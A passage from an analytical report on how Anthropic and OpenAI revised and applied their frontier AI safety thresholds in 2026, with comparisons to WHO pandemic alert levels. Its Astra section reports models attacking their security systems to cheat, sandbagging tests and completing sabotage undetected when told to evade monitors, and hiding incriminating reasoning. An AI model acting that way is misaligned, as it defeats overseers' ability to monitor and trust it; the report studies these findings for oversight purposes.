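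| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race against careless rivals, where a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell which situation it is in.

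The new version also stops setting out safeguards for higher levels in advance. According to GovAI, the old policy covered two levels beyond current capabilities, and the new one covers only the next. Anthropic had come to see a fixed list of controls for future models as "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue. It has kept the AI Safety Level names for safeguards already in place, such as ASL-3, but removed references to the ASL-4 standards. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model now appears only in the recommendations for the whole industry.

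#### The company's reasons

Anthropic said three problems together made the old policy hard to keep: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and a company could not meet the highest requirements alone. On the last problem, it cited the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

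Anthropic's central argument is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This depends on how much the other developers' risks grow when one pauses. Suppose five developers each add one unit of risk. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls from 5 to 4. If the other four gain its customers and each rises to 1.2 units, the total is 4.8 and the pause has still reduced risk. If each rises to 1.3 units, the total is 5.2 and the pause has increased it. Nobody has measured this effect, and Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

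The calculation also leaves out how a pause would affect other people's decisions. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred governments and rivals to act. Anthropic would not have the same effect by reporting that the risk is unacceptably high while still defending the release.

#### What Anthropic offered instead

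Risk Reports are the main replacement. In them, Anthropic must describe what its models can do and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by rivals' models. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on this comparison, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

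Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals against which it publicly grades itself. It says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. By April 2026 it had met two goals. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which was fairly easy because the projects only had to be started.

Anthropic set a more demanding goal later, in February. It aimed to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by its deadline of January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed the work on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but unlike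 most thresholds, the goal specified a comparison that the company could have failed.

#### Broken promise or honest correction?

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's old policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a threshold unless it was certain of safety. An executive defended easing the policy, saying it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

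Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Anthropic can reply that the pledge was always conditional, because a footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones. GovAI accepts this but notes that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Some people still think the pledge was stronger than the company now suggests. Either way, the footnote is a weak defence, because Anthropic put the promise on the first page and the exception in a footnote, and should have expected people to remember the promise.

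GovAI's researchers were rather negative about the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the roadmap. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They worry about this less than other critics do because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability. And if the company believes no developer can solve the problem alone, then by its own logic it must campaign harder for regulation.

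Nine months later, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, until January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the six-week delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger.

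A company can evidently pause without having pledged to, and Anthropic had already clarified in April that it remained free to do so. Under the old pledge, however, a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were adequate, whereas the training delay has a fixed length. If the new safeguards aren't ready in January, the reported plan doesn't require Anthropic to wait longer.

### Smaller changes after version 3.0

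Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026. The first, version 3.1, mostly clarified the text, according to the changelog in version 3.4. But the other three changed thresholds, oversight or access to reports.

In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The old and new wordings differ in both the help a model gives and the harm that could follow.

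| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps a capable group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support | Lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise need one of a few world-leading specialists |
| Possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Could match or exceed that of COVID-19 |

The new wording is stricter about harm, because it covers a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, which the old wording left out. It is probably looser about how much help a model can give. A model that saves an expert team several months of work might have counted as giving "significant" help under the February wording, but it would meet the May wording only if it could stand in for a rare specialist. Whether a given model is now more or less likely to cross the threshold depends on which change matters more for that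 model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on this change and on the revised threshold for AI research, so its readers can at least see that the criteria have changed.

The revisions also strengthened oversight in one respect and weakened it in another. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to the unredacted reports. It now guarantees them a minimally redacted version and promises the full text to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a fair reason, but fewer employees can now check whether a redaction hides something important.

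### Earlier disputes

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so it preferred to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It applied ASL-3 less than two months later.

Version 2.2 followed on May 14, the same month Anthropic applied ASL-3, and reduced what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all insiders compromised by a state and all other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. The argument is reasonable,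 but it does not seem to rest on anything Anthropic had learned that spring, so Anthropic should expect people to be suspicious of a change made just before the standard took effect.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it grades by level. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor for violations. These rules apply to customers after release and don't require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is beforehand, so a much more persuasive model would no longer trigger any action under the levels. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The company's head of preparedness said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

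#### Clauses about rivals

The same revision added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival, under conditions that include staying more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Fortune's summary suggests, which said OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

Anthropic's equivalent clause broadened over time from emergencies to ordinary competition. GovAI traces it to the first version of the policy, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it required Anthropic to then invest significantly in making the case for regulation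 to the US government.

Suppose one developer's safeguards score 10 and its rival's score 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the more careful developer could drop to 5 if it judged that overall risk would hardly change. The rival couldn't use the clause to go lower, because it is already the less protective of the two. The clause therefore lets the least careful developer determine how careful the others have to be, though it doesn't set off repeated cuts that end at zero.

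Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it if rivals raise theirs. In the example, it might start at 5 and make a significant effort to reach 8 if a rival showed that 8 was feasible. Under the old clause, one careless developer could lead the others to lower their standards. The risk now is that every developer stays at 5 because each is waiting for another to move first.

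### Telling learning from lowering the bar

A company that revises its criteria because it has learned something may publish a very similar explanation to one that wants an easier rule. Four checks help tell them apart.

- **Timing.** Did the company change the criterion before or after a model came near it?
- **Direction.** Does the new version require more of the company or less?
- **Explanation.** Did the company publish its reasons and a marked-up text showing each change?
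- **Overlap.** Did the company also apply the old criterion to the models it judged under the new one?

| Revision | Timing | Direction | Explanation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Same month as it applied ASL-3 | Looser | Reasons and marked-up text | None reported in the changelog |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Two weeks after it said its AI-research threshold was getting harder to rule out | Current safeguards unchanged, future promises looser, reporting stricter | Long explanation, no marked-up text on its version page | Old research threshold applied to Claude Opus 4.6 just before the change |
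| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, May 2026 | Unclear | Stricter on harm, probably looser on help | One line in the changelog and marked-up text | None reported in the changelog |
| OpenAI's new monitoring, August 2026 | After an incident | Stricter | Reasons, but no revised framework to compare | High and Critical still apply |

Version 3.0 gets a mixed result. Anthropic explained the rewrite at length, and a marked-up text would have been of limited use because the whole document changed. The timing is more awkward, because the rewrite removed a threshold that the company was struggling to stay clearly below.

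The timing of a revision is weak evidence by itself that the revision is self-serving. Companies learn most about a criterion when a model is close to meeting it, so honest corrections also tend to come then. Suppose that 90% of self-serving revisions and 60% of honest ones come when a model is near the level. Someone who initially thinks the two kinds equally likely should then think it only 60% likely that a revision made at that point is self-serving, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

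A revision that loosens the rule is more likely to be self-serving. If 95% of self-serving revisions loosen the rule and 40% of honest ones do, a loosening raises the odds that the revision is self-serving from 1.5 to about 3.6, or a probability of 78%. If the company also publishes the result under the old criterion, and 10% of self-serving companies would do this compared with 50% of honest ones, the probability falls to about 42%. The percentages are invented and the calculation treats the checks as independent, but this overlap between the old and new criteria deserves the most weight because it is the hardest to fake. A company that moved a threshold to avoid crossing it would have to disclose that its model crossed the old one.

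Applying the old and new criteria side by side also takes little extra work, because the company has usually run most of the necessary tests already. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic could state whether each new model meets the February wording, the May wording or both, and do this for two or three Risk Reports. If the answers never differed, the revision would have made no practical difference yet. If a model met only the February wording, readers would know what the change had allowed.

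## Two escalations in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each declared for the first time that it had reached one of its most serious levels. OpenAI's was the Critical level for cyberattacks, whose criterion it had not changed since April 2025. Anthropic's was the threshold for automated AI research, which it had rewritten in February and revised in April and July. Having a number at the centre of its criterion did not clearly make Anthropic's decision easier. OpenAI, whose criterion consists entirely of words, went from its first public doubt to a determination in 25 days. Anthropic announced its determination almost four months after the date by which METR thinks the company had plausibly crossed the threshold.

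### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI made its first decision about Astra after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement contained no scores, and OpenAI called the evaluations preliminary.

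OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Work that met the controls could continue. Because OpenAI announced the controls at the same time as its doubt, its rule on halting development at Critical did not stop all work on the model. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra.

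| Date | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls |
| August 28 | Its new requirements for training were in place | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | Astra met Critical, and its safeguards were good enough for release | Announced limits on who could use Astra for advanced hacking work |
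| September 3 | No change | Released Astra |

By September 1, OpenAI had firmer evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less text. It also found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) during the test and used them in an attack.

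Specialists then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a file, broke out of the sandbox meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This evidence mostly concerns the first of the two ways to meet the Critical criterion, finding and exploiting zero-days in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described two hardened targets, or three if V8 counts separately, and whether that is enough depends on how "many" is read. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which condition Astra met or how much the specialists had helped. It based its conclusion on all the evidence together.

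That judgement seems fair, because hospitals and banks depend on browsers and operating systems. The vague wording made it easier for OpenAI to escalate on the evidence it had, but a company that wanted to avoid the level could have used the same wording to argue that two or three systems weren't enough.

The determination itself changed fairly little. OpenAI declared the level and judged its safeguards sufficient in the same post, and most of the controls on internal work dated from its precautionary decision in August.

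### Releasing a model at the top level

OpenAI had to guard against customers using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had requested. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and tighter restrictions on accounts it considers risky. But the 8.5% failure rate helps explain why OpenAI also limited who could use the most advanced capabilities.

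To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, while Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI pointed out that the testers had instructed it to do this, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

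The reasoning of Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, is harder to monitor. Even so, monitoring that reasoning is one of the main safeguards OpenAI added for the model.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber features first, and that OpenAI accepted that this restriction would prevent some legitimate security work. The monitoring could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking.

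OpenAI's top level delayed Astra's release by weeks but did not prevent it. The model reached the public 27 days after the first warning and two days after the determination. This is open to objection, because people who read that a model creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm might reasonably expect its developer not to release it.

OpenAI can accurately reply that Critical only ever required sufficient safeguards first and was never a ban. The decision to release therefore depends less on the capability threshold than on whether the safeguards are "sufficient". That term is at least as vague as "many", and OpenAI also judges whether the safeguards meet it.

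It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the level caused, because OpenAI was already rebuilding its security after the Hugging Face attack and would probably have held back some of the work on Astra anyway.

### Five wordings for one threshold

Anthropic has worded its threshold for AI research in five ways since October 2024.

| Date | Condensed wording |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically accelerates scaling, so that one year brings as much as two average years from 2018 to 2024 |
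| March 2025 | The same two capabilities, now as separate levels called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | As before, with a clarification that the doubling applies to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Progress doubles compared with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help, automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely |

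The February, April and July rows leave out the separate route of models replacing Anthropic's whole research staff.

The first wording was already close to numerical. According to *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, Anthropic would measure the acceleration by the effective training compute of the world's most capable model. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. Evidence that the threshold had been reached could therefore have come from a rival's model. Anthropic also counted an acceleration that it "observed or projected", so the threshold has allowed for forecasts from the start.

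When Anthropic separated the two levels in March 2025, it made the upper one far more demanding, requiring at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model. Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This test was useful early on, but it had probably stopped ruling out either level by early 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

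Anthropic acknowledged in April that its February 2026 wording, "compress two years" into one, could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress.

The choice makes a large difference. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the pace of progress at the time had only about doubled. In the February survey on Opus 4.6, some staff had already reported productivity gains well over 100%. Such estimates are unreliable, but a threshold for doubled productivity would probably have been met months before November. Anthropic's explanation is still believable, because the 2024 wording also concerned the pace of scaling rather than each researcher's output.

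In July, Anthropic addressed the case where AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have halved because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools restore it to its old pace. AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that the pace in such a case might stay constant, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. Excluding this case fits that purpose, but it also means that a company could owe half its progress to AI and remain below the threshold.

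The July version took effect on the 8th, and Anthropic's next risk report assessed the company as of the 15th. The revision may not have changed the result, and Anthropic could have shown this by also publishing its assessment under the April wording.

### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report and found in May that it did not adequately support the conclusion.

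Much of METR's criticism concerned the survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the limited choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Even if all 16 had answered no, as many as one in six similar employees might have answered yes. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

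METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly for reasons not in the report. METR's own tests had since shown limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

#### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. In it, the company revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, or roughly a month of progress.

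Anthropic determined that it had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

METR reviewed this section too, with access to the unredacted report, and published its findings on November 5. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than a factor of 2" is true, but few readers would guess from it how close the figure was to 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had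 not. METR still thought the risk was low.

#### METR's estimate of the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a separate investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and had interviewed about 15 key staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

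METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's index that combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages Mowshowitz quoted. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. An outsider could not have reproduced the 1.9 estimate from released models alone, because adding recent internal models had raised it from about 1.7.

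METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it saw more data.

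Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report of about 100 pages. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That is a good reason to hide a training technique but a weaker one to hide how fast Anthropic expects its models to improve, unless the forecast would reveal the technique.

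People with much of the same information still disagreed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

#### The determination in a share prospectus

Anthropic announced its decision in a document for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner traces how the company changed the relevant passage over 15 days. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

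The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because a company can expect progress to double without having a model that doubles it by itself. But the filing did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

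Anthropic's redactions also kept forecasts for future models out of METR's public report. The determination was based on expected progress, so the public lacked the forecasts needed to judge it.

### What sped and slowed the two decisions

The difference in speed is probably mostly due to the kind of evidence needed. One working exploit is strong evidence that a model can write exploits, and a specialist can confirm it in about a day, but a change in the rate of progress can only be seen across several models.

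Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and measurements of the rise can be off by up to 2 points. If the pace doubles, the index gains an extra 2 points in about two and a half months, so people can soon tell that the pace has changed. It would take a year to tell a doubled pace from 1.8 times the normal pace, because the two differ by only 2 points a year, and more than six years to tell it from 1.97 times the normal pace.

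Anthropic's wording avoids some of this delay by counting a doubling that the company expects. This let Anthropic act before the evidence was complete, which is sensible for a threshold on something that might accelerate quickly. However, outsiders can check an observed doubling much more easily than an expected one.

The default for uncertain cases also mattered. OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule out Critical. Anthropic's 2025 policy had the same default, but under the July 2026 wording, the research threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that the conditions hold. With a factor of 1.97, Anthropic could hardly have argued that it was far below 2, so under the earlier default it would probably have had to escalate in August.

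#### The price of saying yes

OpenAI had less to lose from escalating in August than it would have had in June. Much of what the Critical level required was already under way, because OpenAI was strengthening its isolation and monitoring in response to the Hugging Face attack. Delay and the monitors were still expensive, but OpenAI could expect to release Astra once the work was done.

For Anthropic, the price had fallen a long way since 2025, because the threshold no longer committed it to security against states. Anthropic's own plan at the threshold includes:

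- ambitious research projects on security
- central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems
- regular assessments of its models' alignment
- internal testers who find jailbreaks better than its bug bounty does
- risk reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic had already done some of this work, and none of the five items requires a pause. This fits GovAI's argument that a company is more willing to admit reaching a threshold when the response is manageable. One case is not enough to show that the easier response led to the admission, and Anthropic had other reasons to make it.

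The share sale may have given the company's lawyers a reason to want early disclosure, whatever its safety policy required, because a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow down, and a declaration that AI was about to double the pace of progress supported that call.

#### Who made the decision

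Executives had the final say at both companies. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data but no part in the decision, and its review of the company's position as of July 15 came out 113 days after that date. If METR had made the decision, it would not necessarily have escalated earlier, since most of its researchers leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. A rule requiring escalation once a crossing was "plausible" would have made more difference than a new decision-maker.

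Mowshowitz takes such documents "seriously" but no longer literally. Mowshowitz expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is close to the second pattern, because OpenAI escalated without showing that its evidence met every phrase of the criterion. Anthropic revised its threshold twice in the months before declaring it met, as in the first pattern, but it based that declaration on a forecast, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to avoid the threshold.

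Mowshowitz still prefers companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons for an exception. Companies would sometimes adopt safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, but outsiders would have a much clearer idea of what a threshold commits a company to.

### What a numerical criterion would have changed

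If OpenAI had defined "many" as ten hardened systems, the evidence it published on September 1 would not have been enough, and the company would have had to test more systems or leave Astra's level undecided. This would have delayed the formal determination but probably not the safeguards, because OpenAI introduced many of them when it could not rule the level out. However, a company using such a number might wrongly treat a score of three out of ten as proof that the model was safe enough for the lower level.

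Anthropic took months to decide even though it already had a numerical threshold, partly because it had no published rule for handling uncertainty. METR's October estimate of 1.9 had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2, so it could neither establish a doubling nor rule one out.

| Rule for using the estimate | Result with METR's October figures |
|---|---|
| Escalate if the whole interval is above 2 | No, because the lower end is 1.5 |
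| Escalate if the best estimate is above 2 | No, because the estimate is 1.9 |
| Escalate unless the whole interval is below 2 | Yes, because the upper end is 2.8 |

The last rule would almost certainly have required escalation in July too, since any realistic interval around 1.97 includes 2. If METR's October interval is loosely treated as a probability distribution, there was about a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2. A company that considered a missed danger only twice as bad as a needless response should escalate when the probability exceeds one in three, so it should have escalated in October.

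The baseline also needs a definition. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant AI help and the pace it would expect now without such help. With METR's figures, the two comparisons give different results. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI has added 0.72. Without AI, progress would be about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI has sped it up by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.18), well short of a doubling.

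This arithmetic is rough, because the effects of AI and other causes may multiply rather than add. But it shows that two assessors could accept all of METR's estimates and still disagree about how close Anthropic was. It also suggests that Anthropic's determination in November depended heavily on how much it expected progress to speed up.

A measure that changes earlier could have helped more than a more precise definition of doubling. Anthropic's index tracks how much of its AI research its models carry out. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that a model "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction, with a person overseeing. Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February and 26% by August.

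An alert set at 10% would have gone off between those dates, before METR began its investigation and before finished models showed a clear trend. The index would work better as an alert, like Google's alert thresholds, with a fixed response such as commissioning METR's investigation at once. It could not replace the threshold itself, because a model might lead a quarter of the tasks without making research much faster, and Anthropic concedes that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

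## What alert levels in other fields show about timing

Two AI escalations are too few to show whether criteria stated in words generally speed up or delay decisions. Health officials, US security officials and volcanologists have used graded levels for much longer, and reviewers have compared many of their decisions with what happened next. In health and volcanology, the reviewers found more late decisions than hasty ones. The US terrorism alert failed differently, because officials left it raised for years.

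### The 2009 pandemic phases

In April 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a revised six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, just as a new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, began to spread. The upper phases depended on where the virus was spreading, not on how ill it made people.

| Phase | Criterion, condensed | Main action for affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters, but too little spread between people to sustain outbreaks in a community | Prepare and test national plans |
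| 4 | Verified spread between people that can sustain community outbreaks | Try to contain the virus quickly |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | Carry out the national pandemic plan |
| 6 | The same, plus at least one country in another region | Carry out the national pandemic plan |

The definition of Phase 6 includes numbers, but someone still has to judge whether an outbreak is "sustained" and "community-level". WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, made that judgment with advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. By June 9, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases, but some of those countries may have had only infected travellers, so the count alone did not show whether the outbreak met the definition. On June 11 the committee unanimously advised moving to Phase 6, and Chan declared it that evening.

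Some critics accused WHO of rushing the declaration to enrich vaccine makers, because some of the companies' advance contracts took effect at Phase 6. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), written by an outside review committee, found that WHO had waited until the evidence of sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. It found no sign of commercial influence.

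They thought WHO was partly to blame for the suspicion. One of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which was never part of the formal definition. WHO changed the page without notice or explanation, so it looked as if the organisation had loosened its definition. It also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until August 2010, to protect them from outside pressure. Five members and an adviser turned out to have declared possible conflicts of interest, although WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.

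The scale itself also caused confusion. Two days before the declaration, Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, correctly told reporters that Phase 6 would not mean people were getting more seriously ill. But most people will assume that the top level of a six-level scale is the most dangerous one. WHO recommended the same actions to affected countries at Phase 6 as at Phase 5. Much of Phase 6's practical importance came from the vaccine contracts that others had tied to it.

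WHO's review committee called the phases needlessly complex and suggested three: baseline, alert and pandemic. It wanted to keep defining a pandemic by its spread but also report its severity, with numerical definitions of "mild", "moderate" and "severe" so that different observers would use the words consistently. Officials would practise measuring severity in every influenza epidemic.

### An emergency with no intermediate level

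WHO can also declare a public health emergency of international concern when an extraordinary event threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides, again with advice from an Emergency Committee. For H1N1, Chan declared the emergency on April 25, 2009, the day the committee first met, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*.

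WHO's Director-General declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an international emergency on August 8, 2014. Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015) puts this almost five months after the outbreak took hold. By May 2015, more than 11,000 people had died. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which reviewed WHO's response, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. In its interim findings, the panel could not explain why warnings between May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response.

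The panel partly blamed the design of the rules. According to Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015), it argued that the Director-General had only a "binary decision", to declare an emergency or not. The panel recommended an intermediate level, which would encourage WHO to convene the Emergency Committee earlier in a crisis.

The argument is partly convincing, because officials who can only declare a full emergency have a reason to wait until they are sure. But the rule was just as binary in 2009, when Chan used it at once. So the wording and number of levels can't explain the whole difference between the two cases.

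Officials may also have worried that other countries would react to a declaration in ways that hurt the countries it was meant to help, which would be a respectable reason to hesitate. In both outbreaks some governments went beyond WHO's advice on travel or trade. Several banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada in 2009, although pork did not spread the virus. The panel found that travel restrictions during the Ebola outbreak harmed the affected countries politically, economically and socially.

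WHO (2015) passed the idea of an intermediate level to another review committee, and when Covid-19 appeared, WHO could still only declare an emergency or not declare one. The Emergency Committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and could not agree. WHO declared the emergency a week later, on January 30. An intermediate level would have suited that week well, because the experts agreed that the outbreak deserved attention but were divided over declaring a full emergency. On March 11 WHO described Covid-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal force under the rules, but many people took it as a more serious alarm than the emergency declaration.

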